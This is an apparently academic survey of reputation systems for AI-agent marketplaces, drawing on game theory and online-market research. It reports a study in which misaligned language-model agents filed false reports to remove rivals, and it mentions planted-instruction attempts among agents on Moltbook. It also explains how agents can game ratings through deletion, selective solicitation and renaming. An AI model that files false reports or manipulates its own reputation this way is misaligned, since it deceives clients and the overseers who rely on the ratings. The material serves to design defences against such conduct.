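Cooperation doesn't always collapse in this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Let g be what a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates, and l what a player loses by cooperating with a partner who defects. Pei calls the players' actions complements if g is no larger than l, so that a player gives up least by cooperating when the partner cooperates too, and substitutes if g is larger than l.

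As in the repair game, players with the most valuable record always defect, because another good entry can't help them. Their record is valuable only if others cooperate with them more than with anyone else. When actions are complements, anyone willing to cooperate with a player who always defects is at least as willing to cooperate with any other player. Players with the best record are then treated no better than those with the worst, and nobody cooperates. This argument covers all equilibria that survive small private differences in players' preferences.

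When actions are substitutes, players can reward past cooperation by tolerating present defection. Pei divides the players into juniors, who have no cooperative entry, and seniors, who have at least one. Seniors always defect, while juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes cooperate with one another. In effect, each player cooperates once and then benefits from the cooperation of later arrivals.

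For example, suppose g = 1, l = 0.2, players stay for five periods on average, and they care about the future as much as the present. In equilibrium, juniors make up 23% of the population and cooperate with other juniors 32% of the time, and 19% of all actions are cooperative. Longer lives reduce this last share, because each player still cooperates only once and seniors increasingly outnumber the juniors who support them. If players also value each period 5% less than the one before, the arrangement breaks down once expected lives exceed about 170 periods. It also fails when lives are very short, because a junior is then unlikely to stay long enough to be rewarded.

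This exception doesn't apply to the repair agent. Clients gain from trusting an agent that does good work and lose from trusting one that doesn't, so for them trust and quality are complements. Pei points out in the 2024 draft of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that this is true of buyers in any product-choice game, so sellers who can delete entries never supply good products in the equilibria described above, even if buyers are also long-lived.

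The anti-folk theorem also covers players who can add false entries but not remove real ones. Their future value, V, can never rise, because a player who expected a better record later could have faked it today. They therefore cooperate only to keep V from falling. But if results are noisy, V sometimes falls even after honest work, and it can fall only by a limited amount, which limits the number of honest jobs. If repairs fail 10% of the time after honest work and 70% after careless work, the limit is 399 honest jobs instead of 57. But if the record shows conduct without error, full cooperation is possible, because a single real bad entry proves guilt and fake praise can't hide it.

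### When some agents are honest by nature

Fudenberg and Levine's result relies on a few agents who are honest whatever the incentives, and the presence of such agents might also give others reason to behave well when entries can be deleted. Pei tests this in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023; forthcoming in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, according to Pei's 2026 publication list). An honest agent always delivers high quality and never deletes anything. An opportunistic agent chooses its quality on each job and can delete the resulting entry for a fee c, which is lower than the cost of good work. Clients see only the remaining entries and don't know the agent's age or how many entries it has deleted.

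An opportunist that deletes its bad entries shows only good ones, just like an honest agent, so the only difference clients can see is the length of the record. Pei finds that opportunists still build reputations in this setting. As their record grows, clients trust them more, and they work honestly less often and delete more. Pei notes that the link between longer records and greater trust fits Livingston's (2005) finding that eBay sellers with more good ratings sold more.

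But building a reputation earns a long-lived opportunist almost nothing. For example, say the deletion fee is 0.1, agents last 10,000 jobs on average and 90% of them are honest, with δ = 0.95 as before. An opportunist will then work honestly only if each good entry adds at least 1.4 percentage points to the chance that clients trust the agent. That chance can't exceed 100%, so opportunists stop working honestly after at most 71 good entries.

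Most honest agents have records far longer than 71 entries. At any moment, only 0.7% of them, or 0.6% of the whole market, have 71 or fewer. If opportunists, who make up 10% of the market, always deleted their bad entries, all of them would have records this short. An agent with a short, clean record would then have only a 6% chance of being honest, although 90% of all agents are honest. Opportunists do good work on fewer than 1% of jobs, so the chance of a good repair from such an agent would be about 7%, well below the 50% that clients require. Clients would refuse to trust agents with short records, and opportunists would have no reason to pay for deletions.

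Some opportunists must therefore leave a bad entry in place at the start, which exposes them and earns them nothing afterwards. Their departure leaves fewer opportunists among the agents with clean records, so clients can begin to trust those agents a little. But an opportunist accepts exposure only if staying hidden is worth no more. Cheating once and leaving the entry must pay at least as much as cheating and deleting on every job. For this to be true, clients can trust a newcomer at most 7% of the time, and the opportunist's average payoff is at most

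(1 − δ)c/δ ≈ 0.005

An agent that clients knew to be honest would earn 1. With a complete record, even an opportunist could earn nearly 1 if it were patient enough. If 90% of agents were honest, clients would trust the opportunist from its first job.

Honest agents start out no better off than opportunists with the same costs and profits, because an opportunist could always copy them and earn as much. After 71 jobs, honest agents have full trust for the remaining 99% of their lives. But at δ = 0.95, a profit 71 jobs away is worth less than 3% of the same profit today, so an operator deciding whether to enter the market with a careful agent would see almost nothing to gain.

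Clients do much better than agents. In the *Online Appendix* (2026) to this paper, Pei shows that when agents live long, clients' average payoff is close to what they would get if they could tell honest agents from opportunists directly. Almost all long records belong to honest agents, and most honest agents have long records. The record still helps clients choose an agent, but it no longer gives opportunists a reason to behave well.

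Pei also finds that the payoff stays low when some clients leave no review, when some periods pass without a client, or when agents differ in their profits and deletion fees. But when agents discount the future mainly because they may go out of business, as the busy operator does, their payoff is sure to be near zero only if honest agents are rare enough.

### Whether honest agents could help by showing less

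Short records look suspicious because honest agents have long ones. Honest agents might therefore try to help by committing to show less. For example, they could publish only their latest 50 entries, half of their entries, or sometimes none. An opportunist could then match an honest agent's record with much less honest work.

Pei proves that, with long-lived agents, no such policy gives opportunists more than they could earn if nobody showed anything. That limit depends on the share of honest agents. If they are a minority in the repair market, clients with no information trust nobody, so an opportunist's payoff stays near zero under every policy. If 90% of agents are honest, these clients trust every agent, and an opportunist cheats on every job, pays 0.1 to delete each bad entry and keeps 1.4. Showing less can raise agents' profits in this market, but only because clients rely on most agents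 being honest, and opportunists still cheat.

### Cost, age and dates

These results assume that deletion is cheap. If deleting a bad entry costs the repair agent more than 0.5, the cost of good work, a patient agent can again secure nearly 1 without deleting anything. Pei's proof has to rule out the possibility that an agent would still delete entries at that cost to protect a valuable record. Deletion is probably cheap in ordinary markets, where the unhappy customer has already suffered the loss, and it is free for an agent that keeps its own record.

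Clients must also be unable to see how many jobs the agent has done. If every job has a number, a deleted entry leaves a gap, and clients can punish gaps. The agent can no longer keep its present record by deleting the latest entry, so its future value can fall. Gaps also appear when clients don't report, but this only adds noise. Suppose clients who report always praise good jobs, and agents delete all complaints. If half of clients stay silent, an honest job leaves a gap half the time and a careless one always does. With h = 0.5 and d = 1, the formula given earlier puts the honest agent's payoff at 0.5. The payoff is 0.88 if a fifth of clients stay silent, and the incentive disappears if two-thirds do. Numbering jobs is therefore much more useful where most clients report.

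According to Pei's 2024 draft, showing only ratings from the last six months could also help, while showing only the last 20 ratings would not. An agent with 20 good ratings could stop working honestly, delete every complaint and display the same 20 ratings forever. Under the six-month rule, its good ratings would expire and it would have to earn new ones. Clients would still need to know roughly how many ratings an honest agent normally collects in six months, or the agent could satisfy them with an occasional good job.

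A platform could also wipe whole records at random, which would have the same effect as shortening agents' lives. Pei shows that the 95% limit still applies after such resets. Adding a visible mark to show when a record was reset achieves nothing if the agent can delete the mark.

Deletion can do harm even when agents can't always delete. In one extension, Pei makes the ability to delete random in each period, and a player who can't delete an entry now may be able to later. Applying the method to the repair example shows that long-lived agents do honest work on at most 4% of jobs if they can delete in 99% of periods, and at most 42% if they can delete in 90%. The actual shares could be much lower.

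A simpler model, from *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), gives exact figures for the effect of removing a few bad marks. In this model, people interact once when young and once when old. A young person who exploits a cooperative partner gets a bad mark, which the next partner sees unless it is randomly removed first. Some people are honest by nature and cooperate with anyone who has no mark. The rest are strategic and differ in how much they lose if a partner exploits them.

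Suppose 40% of people are honest, mutual cooperation is worth 1 and exploiting a partner is worth 1.5. If marks always stay, 41% of strategic young people cooperate with an unmarked partner. If one mark in ten disappears, the figure drops to 17%, and if one in six does, none of them cooperate. Removing marks reduces the penalty for exploitation. It also makes a clean record weaker evidence of honesty, so people have less to gain from cooperating with someone who has one. The decline is probably this steep partly because lives in this model are short, so the whole incentive to cooperate has to come from one later meeting.

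### Fixed quality and ratings run by someone else

Deletion is less damaging when clients care about a trait that the agent can't change from job to job. Smirnov and Starkov (2022), Hauser (2023) and Sun (2024) study censorship by sellers whose customers care about the seller's underlying quality, whereas customers in Pei's models care about what the seller does on the current job.

The earlier market, in which 30% of agents are careful and the rest careless, shows the difference. Suppose agents last 20 jobs on average and delete every failure. Careful agents collect good entries three times as fast, and few careless ones last long enough to catch up. Clients who know this can learn a good deal from the number of good entries alone:

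| Good entries shown | Chance that the agent is careful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 11 | 33% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 40 | 91% |

Clients should trust an agent with 11 or more good entries, because the chance of a good repair is then above 50%. That trust gives operators a reason to build careful agents, but not to keep running them once the record is long, so the argument fails if an operator can switch to a cheaper model overnight.

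Hiding information can even encourage good behavior if someone other than the agent decides what to hide. *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) considers a central body that observes every past result and announces only one of a few possible ratings. When buyers see every noisy result, they eventually work out what kind of seller they face, and a self-interested seller then loses its reason to imitate an honest one. Ekmekci shows that a suitable rating system can prevent this and keep the seller's reputation valuable after any history. Vong (2022) also designs ratings that give patient sellers a lasting reason to maintain their reputations.

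In the repair market, a rating body could show clients only one word about the agent, "listed" or "suspended", and none of its past results. Each failed repair would carry about a 1 in 21 chance of permanent suspension. An honest agent would then earn 0.92 per job and have no reason to cut corners. The scheme works because failures reach the rating body at their true rate. If the agent can delete failures before the body sees them, honest and careless agents look the same to it, and no choice of ratings can restore the incentive to behave well.

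## Collecting reports from clients: lessons from online markets

In most markets, a rating body would have to learn of failures from clients. Clients may not bother to report, may fear retaliation from the seller, or may be paid by the seller to write praise. A market's designers can't make clients honest, but they can decide whom to ask, when to publish the answers, what proof to require, and what to conclude when a client doesn't answer.

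### Who is asked

Writing a report takes the client time and mostly helps other people, so a market that relies on volunteers collects too few reports, and those it does collect may be unrepresentative. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, examined 51,062 rare coin auctions held on eBay in 2002. Buyers commented on 68% of the sales, and 99% of their comments were positive.

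A marketplace can pay for the missing reports, but this may not help. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) studied a randomised experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The coupons brought in more reviews, and these were more negative on average. But the treated listings sold as many nights as before, and the quality of their transactions did not improve. The likely reason, according to Fradkin's summary of the experiment, is that the extra reviews tracked a listing's quality less closely than the reviews guests wrote unprompted.

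Who sends the rating request also matters. Suppose the careless repair agent, whose patches work 30% of the time, can choose which clients to ask. After each job it runs its own tests, which pass every good patch and catch 90% of bad ones, and it asks only the clients whose patches passed. If those clients all answer honestly, 81% of its ratings are positive instead of 30%, even though the agent hasn't lied or deleted anything. A marketplace can prevent this by sending the requests itself, either to every client or to a random sample.

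### When reports are published and whether the seller can answer

eBay published each rating as soon as somebody posted it, so whichever side rated second could react to the first rating. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay sales from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. Roughly 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales, but in fact both did in 64%.

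Sellers tended to wait for buyers to rate them first. They rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them, but only 51% of those who had not. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer rated second. Sellers who answered a negative rating with a negative one typically took less than a day, while those who answered a positive rating with a negative one took about three days.

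Retaliation made up less than 1.2% of all paired ratings, but buyers who expected it kept quiet. The risk they faced became measurable in 2007, when eBay added a second set of ratings that only buyers could give, on a five-point scale. eBay published these only as averages, once a seller had received at least ten. When a buyer gave the lowest mark on this scale and also posted a negative public rating, the seller retaliated with a probability of 0.468, compared with 0.004 when the public rating was positive. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest mark hid their dissatisfaction by posting a positive public rating.

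Dellarocas and Wood found signs of the same fear of retaliation in the timing of comments. Each seller could rate a buyer only once, so a seller who had already posted praise could no longer retaliate. After receiving praise, very dissatisfied buyers became about 2.5 times as likely to complain at any given moment. Mildly dissatisfied buyers became about a third as likely to complain, apparently to return the favour.

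One remedy is to hide both ratings until each side has rated or a deadline has passed. MercadoLivre, eBay's marketplace in Brazil, kept ratings hidden for 21 days after a sale. Buyers there rated about as often as eBay buyers in the United States, but they gave neutral, negative or later withdrawn ratings in 19% of cases, compared with 1.4% in the United States. Some of that difference could come from Brazil's postal service or trading customs. RentACoder, where clients hired programmers, offers a cleaner comparison because it switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005 and changed little else. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. But programmers received fewer ratings after the change, and their average rating stayed about the same.

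Bolton and colleagues then compared the remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a good, and the seller chose its quality after learning the price. Buyers and sellers could then pay a small fee to rate each other. One version of the market published ratings openly, a second hid them until both sides had decided, and a third added a rating that only the buyer could give and the seller could not trace.

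| | Open | Hidden | Open plus one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rate | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rate | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in total value over the open market | – | 16% | 27% |

Only the gain from one-sided ratings was statistically significant. Buyers had always punished very poor goods, and with either remedy they became harsher mainly about goods of middling quality.

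More accurate ratings don't necessarily improve trade outside the laboratory. Airbnb also tested hidden ratings. According to Fradkin, who worked on that experiment too, the two sides reciprocated less and wrote more reviews. But the researchers could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples.

Hidden ratings also let a seller who expects a complaint delay its publication until the deadline, by withholding the seller's own rating, and keep selling in the meantime. Under MercadoLivre's rules, a repair agent that completes 1,000 jobs a day could finish 21,000 before the first complaint appeared. A marketplace for agents would need a much shorter deadline, or one-sided ratings, which it can publish immediately. eBay chose one-sided ratings a year before it banned negative ratings of buyers, the ban that Klein and colleagues and Hui's team studied.

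A repair agent cannot retaliate with a bad rating against a client agent that is not rated. The client's operator may still not report a problem if it depends on the repair agent for other work, or if the repair agent's operator threatens to sue.

### Proof of purchase and paid praise

When eBay introduced ratings in 1996, any member could rate any other. In 1999 and 2000 it restricted ratings to people who had traded with each other, but a dishonest seller can still arrange both a trade and a favorable rating for it.

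In *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015) infiltrated five underground markets where online sellers hired people to stage purchases. In two months, more than 11,000 sellers posted at least 219,165 such tasks. Sellers who used these services built their reputations at least ten times as fast as honest sellers, and the platform caught and penalised only 2.2% of those who used them.

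On Amazon, sellers recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller, so the review comes with a real payment and a real delivery. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked products whose sellers recruited in these groups. The products' ratings and sales rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. The paper concluded that most of the products were low quality, which is evidence against the explanation that sellers were only trying to get good new products noticed.

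Paying for reviews can also help buyers, provided the payment doesn't depend on what the review says. Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, let sellers offer a rebate to any buyer who left informative feedback, whether positive or negative. Li, Tadelis and Zhou found in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (2020) that items with the rebate sold nearly 30% more and came from better sellers.

In the example of the careful and careless repair agents, one honest report moves a client's estimate of the chance of a good repair from 0.48 to 0.64 if the report is good, or to 0.33 if it is bad. Buying a report therefore raises the estimate to 0.61 on average for a careful agent and lowers it to 0.43 for a careless one. Only the careful agent gains from paying, so clients can treat an offer to pay for reports as evidence that the agent is careful. The offer is no longer such evidence if the agent can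 choose which clients receive it or can pay only for praise.

US law distinguishes the two kinds of payment in the same way. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 lets businesses pay for reviews, but not on condition that they be positive or negative. It also bans buying or selling fake reviews, including ones written by AI, and bars businesses from using groundless legal threats or intimidation to suppress bad reviews. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. In December 2025 the Commission sent warning letters to ten companies. The rule concerns consumer reviews, and it is unclear whether it would cover a rating that one company's agent gives another's.

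Agents that pay each other electronically leave payment records that could easily support proof of purchase, but few raters use them. According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98% of the feedback entries in ERC-8004 registries on three networks include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Payment records would also show how many clients bought a repair and then left no feedback.

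### How silence is counted

Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales. One has 80 positive ratings, the other has 50, and neither has any negative ones. Both score 100% on the usual measure, the share of ratings that are positive. But 20 of the first seller's buyers left no rating, compared with 50 of the second's, and buyers who leave no rating may be less happy than those who do.

Dellarocas and Wood estimated how unhappy the traders who left no report were. Their method relies on both sides being able to report. As a simple example, suppose a sale goes wrong either for both sides or for neither, and each side decides independently whether to report it. Sellers report 50 bad sales and buyers report 40, including 20 that sellers also reported. Buyers therefore reported 40% of the sellers' 50. If they report 40% of all bad sales, their 40 reports imply a total of 100, 30 of which neither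 side reported.

On eBay a sale could go well for one side and badly for the other, and there were three kinds of rating. Dellarocas and Wood assumed that traders either reported their experience truthfully or said nothing. They then looked for the satisfaction and reporting rates that best explained how often each combination of ratings and silence occurred:

| Buyer's experience | Share of sales | Chance that the buyer reports it |
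|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 81.5% | 82% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Very dissatisfied | 1.1% | 41% |

On these figures, about 55% of silent buyers were dissatisfied. A more detailed version of the model, which also uses the timing of comments and allows each side to react to the other, estimates that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. About one buyer in five was therefore unhappy, although 99% of ratings were positive. Dissatisfaction wasn't always the seller's fault, since some buyers had misunderstood how eBay worked.

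If satisfied buyers leave praise 82% of the time, the seller with 80 positive ratings probably had about 97 satisfied buyers, and the seller with 50 had about 61. This assumes that both sellers' buyers are equally likely to leave ratings. If the second seller deals mostly with programs that never leave ratings, a missing rating is weak evidence of whether the buyer was satisfied.

Mildly dissatisfied clients report so rarely that an agent can profit from careless work. Suppose the repair agent's careless work only mildly annoys clients, who report it 1.7% of the time. Even if one complaint ended the agent's business, a careless job would cost it just 0.017 × 19 ≈ 0.32 in expected future profit, less than the 0.5 it saves. The agent would cut corners even though it can't delete anything. Clients can restore the incentive to work carefully by treating a missing positive rating as a bad mark,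 as they could with gaps in a numbered record. If 18% of satisfied clients leave no rating, an honest agent would then earn 0.89 per job.

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, tested a measure of this kind on eBay. They divided each seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, so sales that drew no rating lowered the score. Nearly all sellers scored close to 100% on the usual measure, but their scores on the new one varied widely. In a randomised experiment, eBay favoured sellers with high scores on the new measure in some buyers' search results but not in others'. The buyers whose results favoured these sellers were more likely to buy on eBay again. This matters to the platform because a disappointed buyer often gives up on the whole site, and the seller responsible bears only part of that loss.

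eBay did not publish the number of silent sales when Dellarocas and Wood wrote, and they argued that it should. The experiment left this number out of sellers' public profiles and used it only for ranking. Sellers who know that silence counts against them have more reason to pester clients for praise or to stage sales, and each staged sale adds a positive rating without adding a silence.

Readers may be able to judge a seller from ordinary ratings if the seller has made many sales and they know how the ratings are biased. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fits a model to eBay data. In that model, ratings reveal a seller's type with over 95% probability after 25 transactions, even though unhappy buyers rate less often. The model treats each seller's type as fixed, so it is more relevant to choosing a good seller than to keeping one honest.

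### Clients that rate automatically

A software client can rate every job with almost no effort, so missing ratings should be much less of a problem. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built Cairn, a service that lets an agent look up the reputation of a tool, data source or other agent before using it and submit a rating afterwards. An add-on for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, automates the rating. After each call to an outside tool, a small language model reads the request and part of the result, then follows written guidelines to give a rating from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless).

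Cairn keeps a running total of good evidence, α, and bad evidence, β, which both start at 1. A rating s adds s to α and 1 − s to β, or less if the rater only inspected the tool without using it. The effect of each rating halves every three days. If n is the amount of evidence that remains, the published score is

c × α/(α + β) + (1 − c) × ½, where c = n/(n + 3)

An agent with no ratings scores 0.5, and c shows the client how much evidence the score is based on. One terrible rating lowers a new agent's score only to 0.46, so a single malicious client can do little damage. Twenty terrible ratings in a row lower it to 0.10.

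The three-day half-life suits a market where the model behind an agent can change overnight, but it also lets a bad agent recover by doing nothing. If nobody rates it again, the score of the agent with twenty terrible ratings rises to 0.37 after nine days and 0.48 after fifteen. By then it looks almost like a newcomer, without having had to change its name.

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent. Some always gave wrong answers, and how accurately the system identified them depended on how clients used the ratings. Accuracy was measured from 0 to 1, with penalties for missing dishonest agents and for flagging honest ones. It was 1.00 when clients picked agents at random, 0.94 when they favoured agents in proportion to their ratings, and 0.07 when they refused to deal with any agent below a cutoff. With a cutoff, low-rated agents got no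 work, so the system didn't get the evidence it needed to identify them. To keep its ratings accurate, a marketplace therefore has to keep sending some jobs, preferably small ones, to agents it distrusts.

Agents that gave all their peers the lowest rating caused almost no false accusations while they were a minority, but as their share approached half, the system falsely accused nearly every honest agent. An operator who can create raters cheaply can create enough of them to outnumber the honest ones.

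Automatic raters can detect differences that aren't reflected in popularity. The researchers had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes (r = 0.03). A second model, rating 3,306 of the same comments, largely agreed with the first (r = 0.85), although less so on middling comments. The first model also flagged 18 attempts to plant instructions in a comment for other agents to follow. Cairn's guidelines give such attempts the lowest possible rating, but this protects the rater only if it recognises them.

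The raters on Moltbook could read everything they had to judge. A client's program that receives a software patch can check whether the patch runs, but it will rate the job within seconds and may miss a fault that takes months to appear. Rating every job removes the bias that arises when some clients leave no rating, but it doesn't make bad work that looks good easier to detect.

Clients may also miss the warnings that Cairn has collected, because its search is less likely to return tools with bad ratings. An agent describes a task, and the service searches for tools that others have used for similar work. In a test on 894 past tasks, the tool that the agent had used appeared among the first five results 65% of the time. For tools with mostly bad ratings, the figure was 34%, because descriptions of failures resemble the task less than descriptions of successes do.

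### Paying clients to tell the truth

A client program can easily rate every job, but it can also easily submit false reports. If nobody can check its reports, a marketplace might compare them with other clients' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed a way to do this, called peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The marketplace uses each client's report to forecast what another client of the same agent will report, and pays the first client according to how accurate the forecast is.

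In the market of careful and careless agents, a client who reports a good repair implies that the next client has a 0.64 chance of reporting one too. A client who reports a bad repair implies a chance of 0.33. Call the forecast q, and let y be 1 if the second client reports a good repair and 0 if not. The marketplace pays the first client 1 − (y − q)². If the second client is honest, the first client's expected payments are:

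| What the client saw | Reports a good repair | Reports a bad repair |
|---|---|---|
| Good repair | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Bad repair | 0.69 | 0.78 |

In both cases, a client expects to earn the most by reporting honestly, even though nobody ever checks a repair. But this holds only because the other client is honest. If both clients always report a good repair, whatever they saw, each gets 1 − (1 − 0.64)² = 0.87, which is more than either could expect from honest reporting. If both always report a bad repair, each gets 0.89. Two clients who can coordinate therefore have no incentive to inspect the repairs.

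*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a payment that removes the gain from praising every agent. It pays clients the rate at which their reports agree about the same agent, minus the rate at which their reports agree about different agents. Clients who praise every agent always agree in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest clients in the repair market agree 65% of the time about the same agent and 50% of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.15.

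But clients can coordinate in a less obvious way. Suppose half of all agents have names beginning with A to M, and clients praise those agents and criticise the rest. Their reports then always match for the same agent and match half the time for different agents, so they earn 0.5, more than three times as much as honest clients. Programs might do something similar without coordinating. Two copies of the same language model may both rate patches higher when they come with a polished explanation, and a payment for agreement would reward that shared bias as if it were knowledge of quality.

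Bolton and colleagues note that the original peer prediction proposal assumes raters have no other reason to distort their reports, and so doesn't deal with retaliation or favours. If a good rating is worth more to the repair agent than the marketplace pays clients for honesty, the agent can pay them more for a good rating.

### Agents that report their rivals

Clients usually gain little from making a false complaint, but competitors often benefit. On an open market, a competitor can become a client by buying one cheap job. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested how language-model agents behave when a complaint can remove a rival. In its three simulated settings, agents marketed products on social media, competed to give the best chatbot answers, or fished from a shared lake. All agents received rules and could report others for breaking them. At first, a single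 report permanently removed its target.

Half the agents were ordinary and half were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt produced the misaligned ones by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, which are unrelated to reporting or to the three settings. In the social media and chatbot settings, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate rivals. The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In the fishing setting, the same agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest, because an agent that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake, whereas in the other two settings an agent benefits from removing any rival.

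They then compared four safer ways of handling reports. Each method's score measures how well it removes violators without removing compliant agents, and random removal would score 1. The first three score columns below are for the fine-tuned agents. The last column gives each method's lowest score across twelve tests, nine of which used agents instructed to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system.

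| What follows a report | Social media | Chatbot | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target removed at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| A small model checks it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Checked, and the reporter removed if wrong | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Checked only if reporters are reliable enough | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

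Removing anyone who files a false report worked very well against agents that lied constantly. But honest agents sometimes make mistakes and so does the model that checks them, so in the chatbot setting with fine-tuned agents this rule did worse than removing agents at random. The last two methods instead give every reporter a reliability score, which is a reputation for reporting. With v confirmed reports and f rejected ones, the score is

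(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new reporter starts with a score of two-thirds. When several agents report the same target, the system adds their scores and runs a check only if the total reaches two-thirds, so it gradually stops acting on reports from agents that lie.

Under this formula, an agent can mix true reports with false ones and keep some influence. With ten of each, it still scores 0.52. The last method in the table therefore makes each false report count more than the one before. If the first counts three times as much as a true one, the second six times and so on, the same agent scores 0.07. This method came first or second in eleven of the twelve tests. It also tolerates honest mistakes, because a false report reduces the reporter's influence but never excludes the reporter from the market.

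Ye and Steinhardt kept the population fixed, apart from removals, so an agent could not escape a low reliability score. In a market where new identities are easy to create, an agent whose score had fallen to 0.17 after it made two false reports could return under a new name with a score of two-thirds. Its next false report would again be enough on its own to trigger a check.

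## Tying the record to someone who cannot discard it

Whitewashing, or taking a new name to escape a bad record, is cruder than deleting single entries because it hides the agent's good entries along with the bad ones.

That restriction restores part of the incentive that deletion removes. If an agent that can only change its name cheats, it loses the difference in value between its current name and a new one. Reputation can therefore deter misconduct that gains the agent no more than that difference. Giving a cheat a worse record than a newcomer's adds no deterrence, because the cheat would switch to a new name.

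How much an agent loses by cheating and then taking a new name depends on how clients treat newcomers. If clients trust every newcomer as much as an agent with a perfect record, the cheat loses nothing. Treating newcomers badly makes cheating less worthwhile, but it also penalizes honest agents entering the market.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how badly newcomers must fare. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma, paired at random each period. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, a share α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them, so players stay for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can look up the history of every name, but players can take new names for free,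 and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

If names were permanent, a mild rule would sustain full cooperation. Players would cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who had followed the rule in the previous period, and defect against anyone who had broken it. This fails when players can change names freely, because a defector can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with them again.

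Players could instead threaten to defect forever after a single defection by anyone. This would deter deliberate defection, but one accidental defection would end all cooperation. They could also mistreat newcomers only in periods that follow a defection, but this hardly helps in a large market. If 1,000 players each defect by accident 1% of the time, only about one period in 23,000 passes without a defection.

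Friedman and Resnick therefore study a convention that imposes dues on newcomers. Players cooperate with others of their own standing, but when a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability q. Veterans who break the convention do best to change their names, and then they face the dues again as newcomers.

To find q, compare what a defector gains and loses. Defecting brings in an extra 1 today. With probability 1 − α, the defector is still in the market next period, now as a newcomer. Dues then cost 2 if the partner is a veteran, because the defector gets −1 instead of 1. They cost 1 if the partner is another newcomer, whom the defector could have exploited under the old name. Ignoring the rare slips, the expected loss is

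(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = (1 − α)(2 − α)q

and it must be at least 1. If players stay for 20 periods on average, like the repair agent, q must be at least 0.54. A newcomer gives up about 1.03 in the first period and later recovers about 0.51 by exploiting newcomers in turn. The net loss is 0.51 out of a possible 20.

| Average stay in periods | Chance that a veteran exploits a newcomer | Share of possible value lost |
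|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 54% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 69% | 11% |

The loss per player is between 0.50 and 0.56 in all three rows, so it matters most where players come and go quickly. A market where operators create each agent for only a few jobs would lose far more than one with long-lived sellers.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than this one, as long as slips are rare, the population is large enough that some slips still happen in nearly every period, and players stay for more than about three periods on average. The proof rests on two observations. The first is that veterans must on average be so much better off than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and coming back as a newcomer. The second is that the least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to exploit newcomers, because each defection lowers the newcomer's payoff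 by 2 but raises the veteran's by 1. Starting newcomers on low-stakes deals wastes more because it makes them worse off without making any veteran better off.

In a large population, one player's defection barely changes the total. Raising dues only after periods with unusually many defections, to spare real newcomers, therefore wouldn't deter anyone from defecting.

Dues take various forms. On eBay, new sellers may have to accept lower prices, and a seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation has to send a card first and hope that the other reciprocates.

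### How long a new name must wait for trust

In the repair market, suppose clients refuse to trust a new name for k periods and trust it from then on. An agent that keeps a good name earns 1 per job from the next period onward, which is worth 19 today. An agent that takes a new name first earns nothing for k periods, so the change costs it

δ(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) = 19 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

| Periods without trust (k) | Cost of losing a good name |
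|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.71 |
| 6 | 5.03 |
| 20 | 12.2 |
| No end | 19 |

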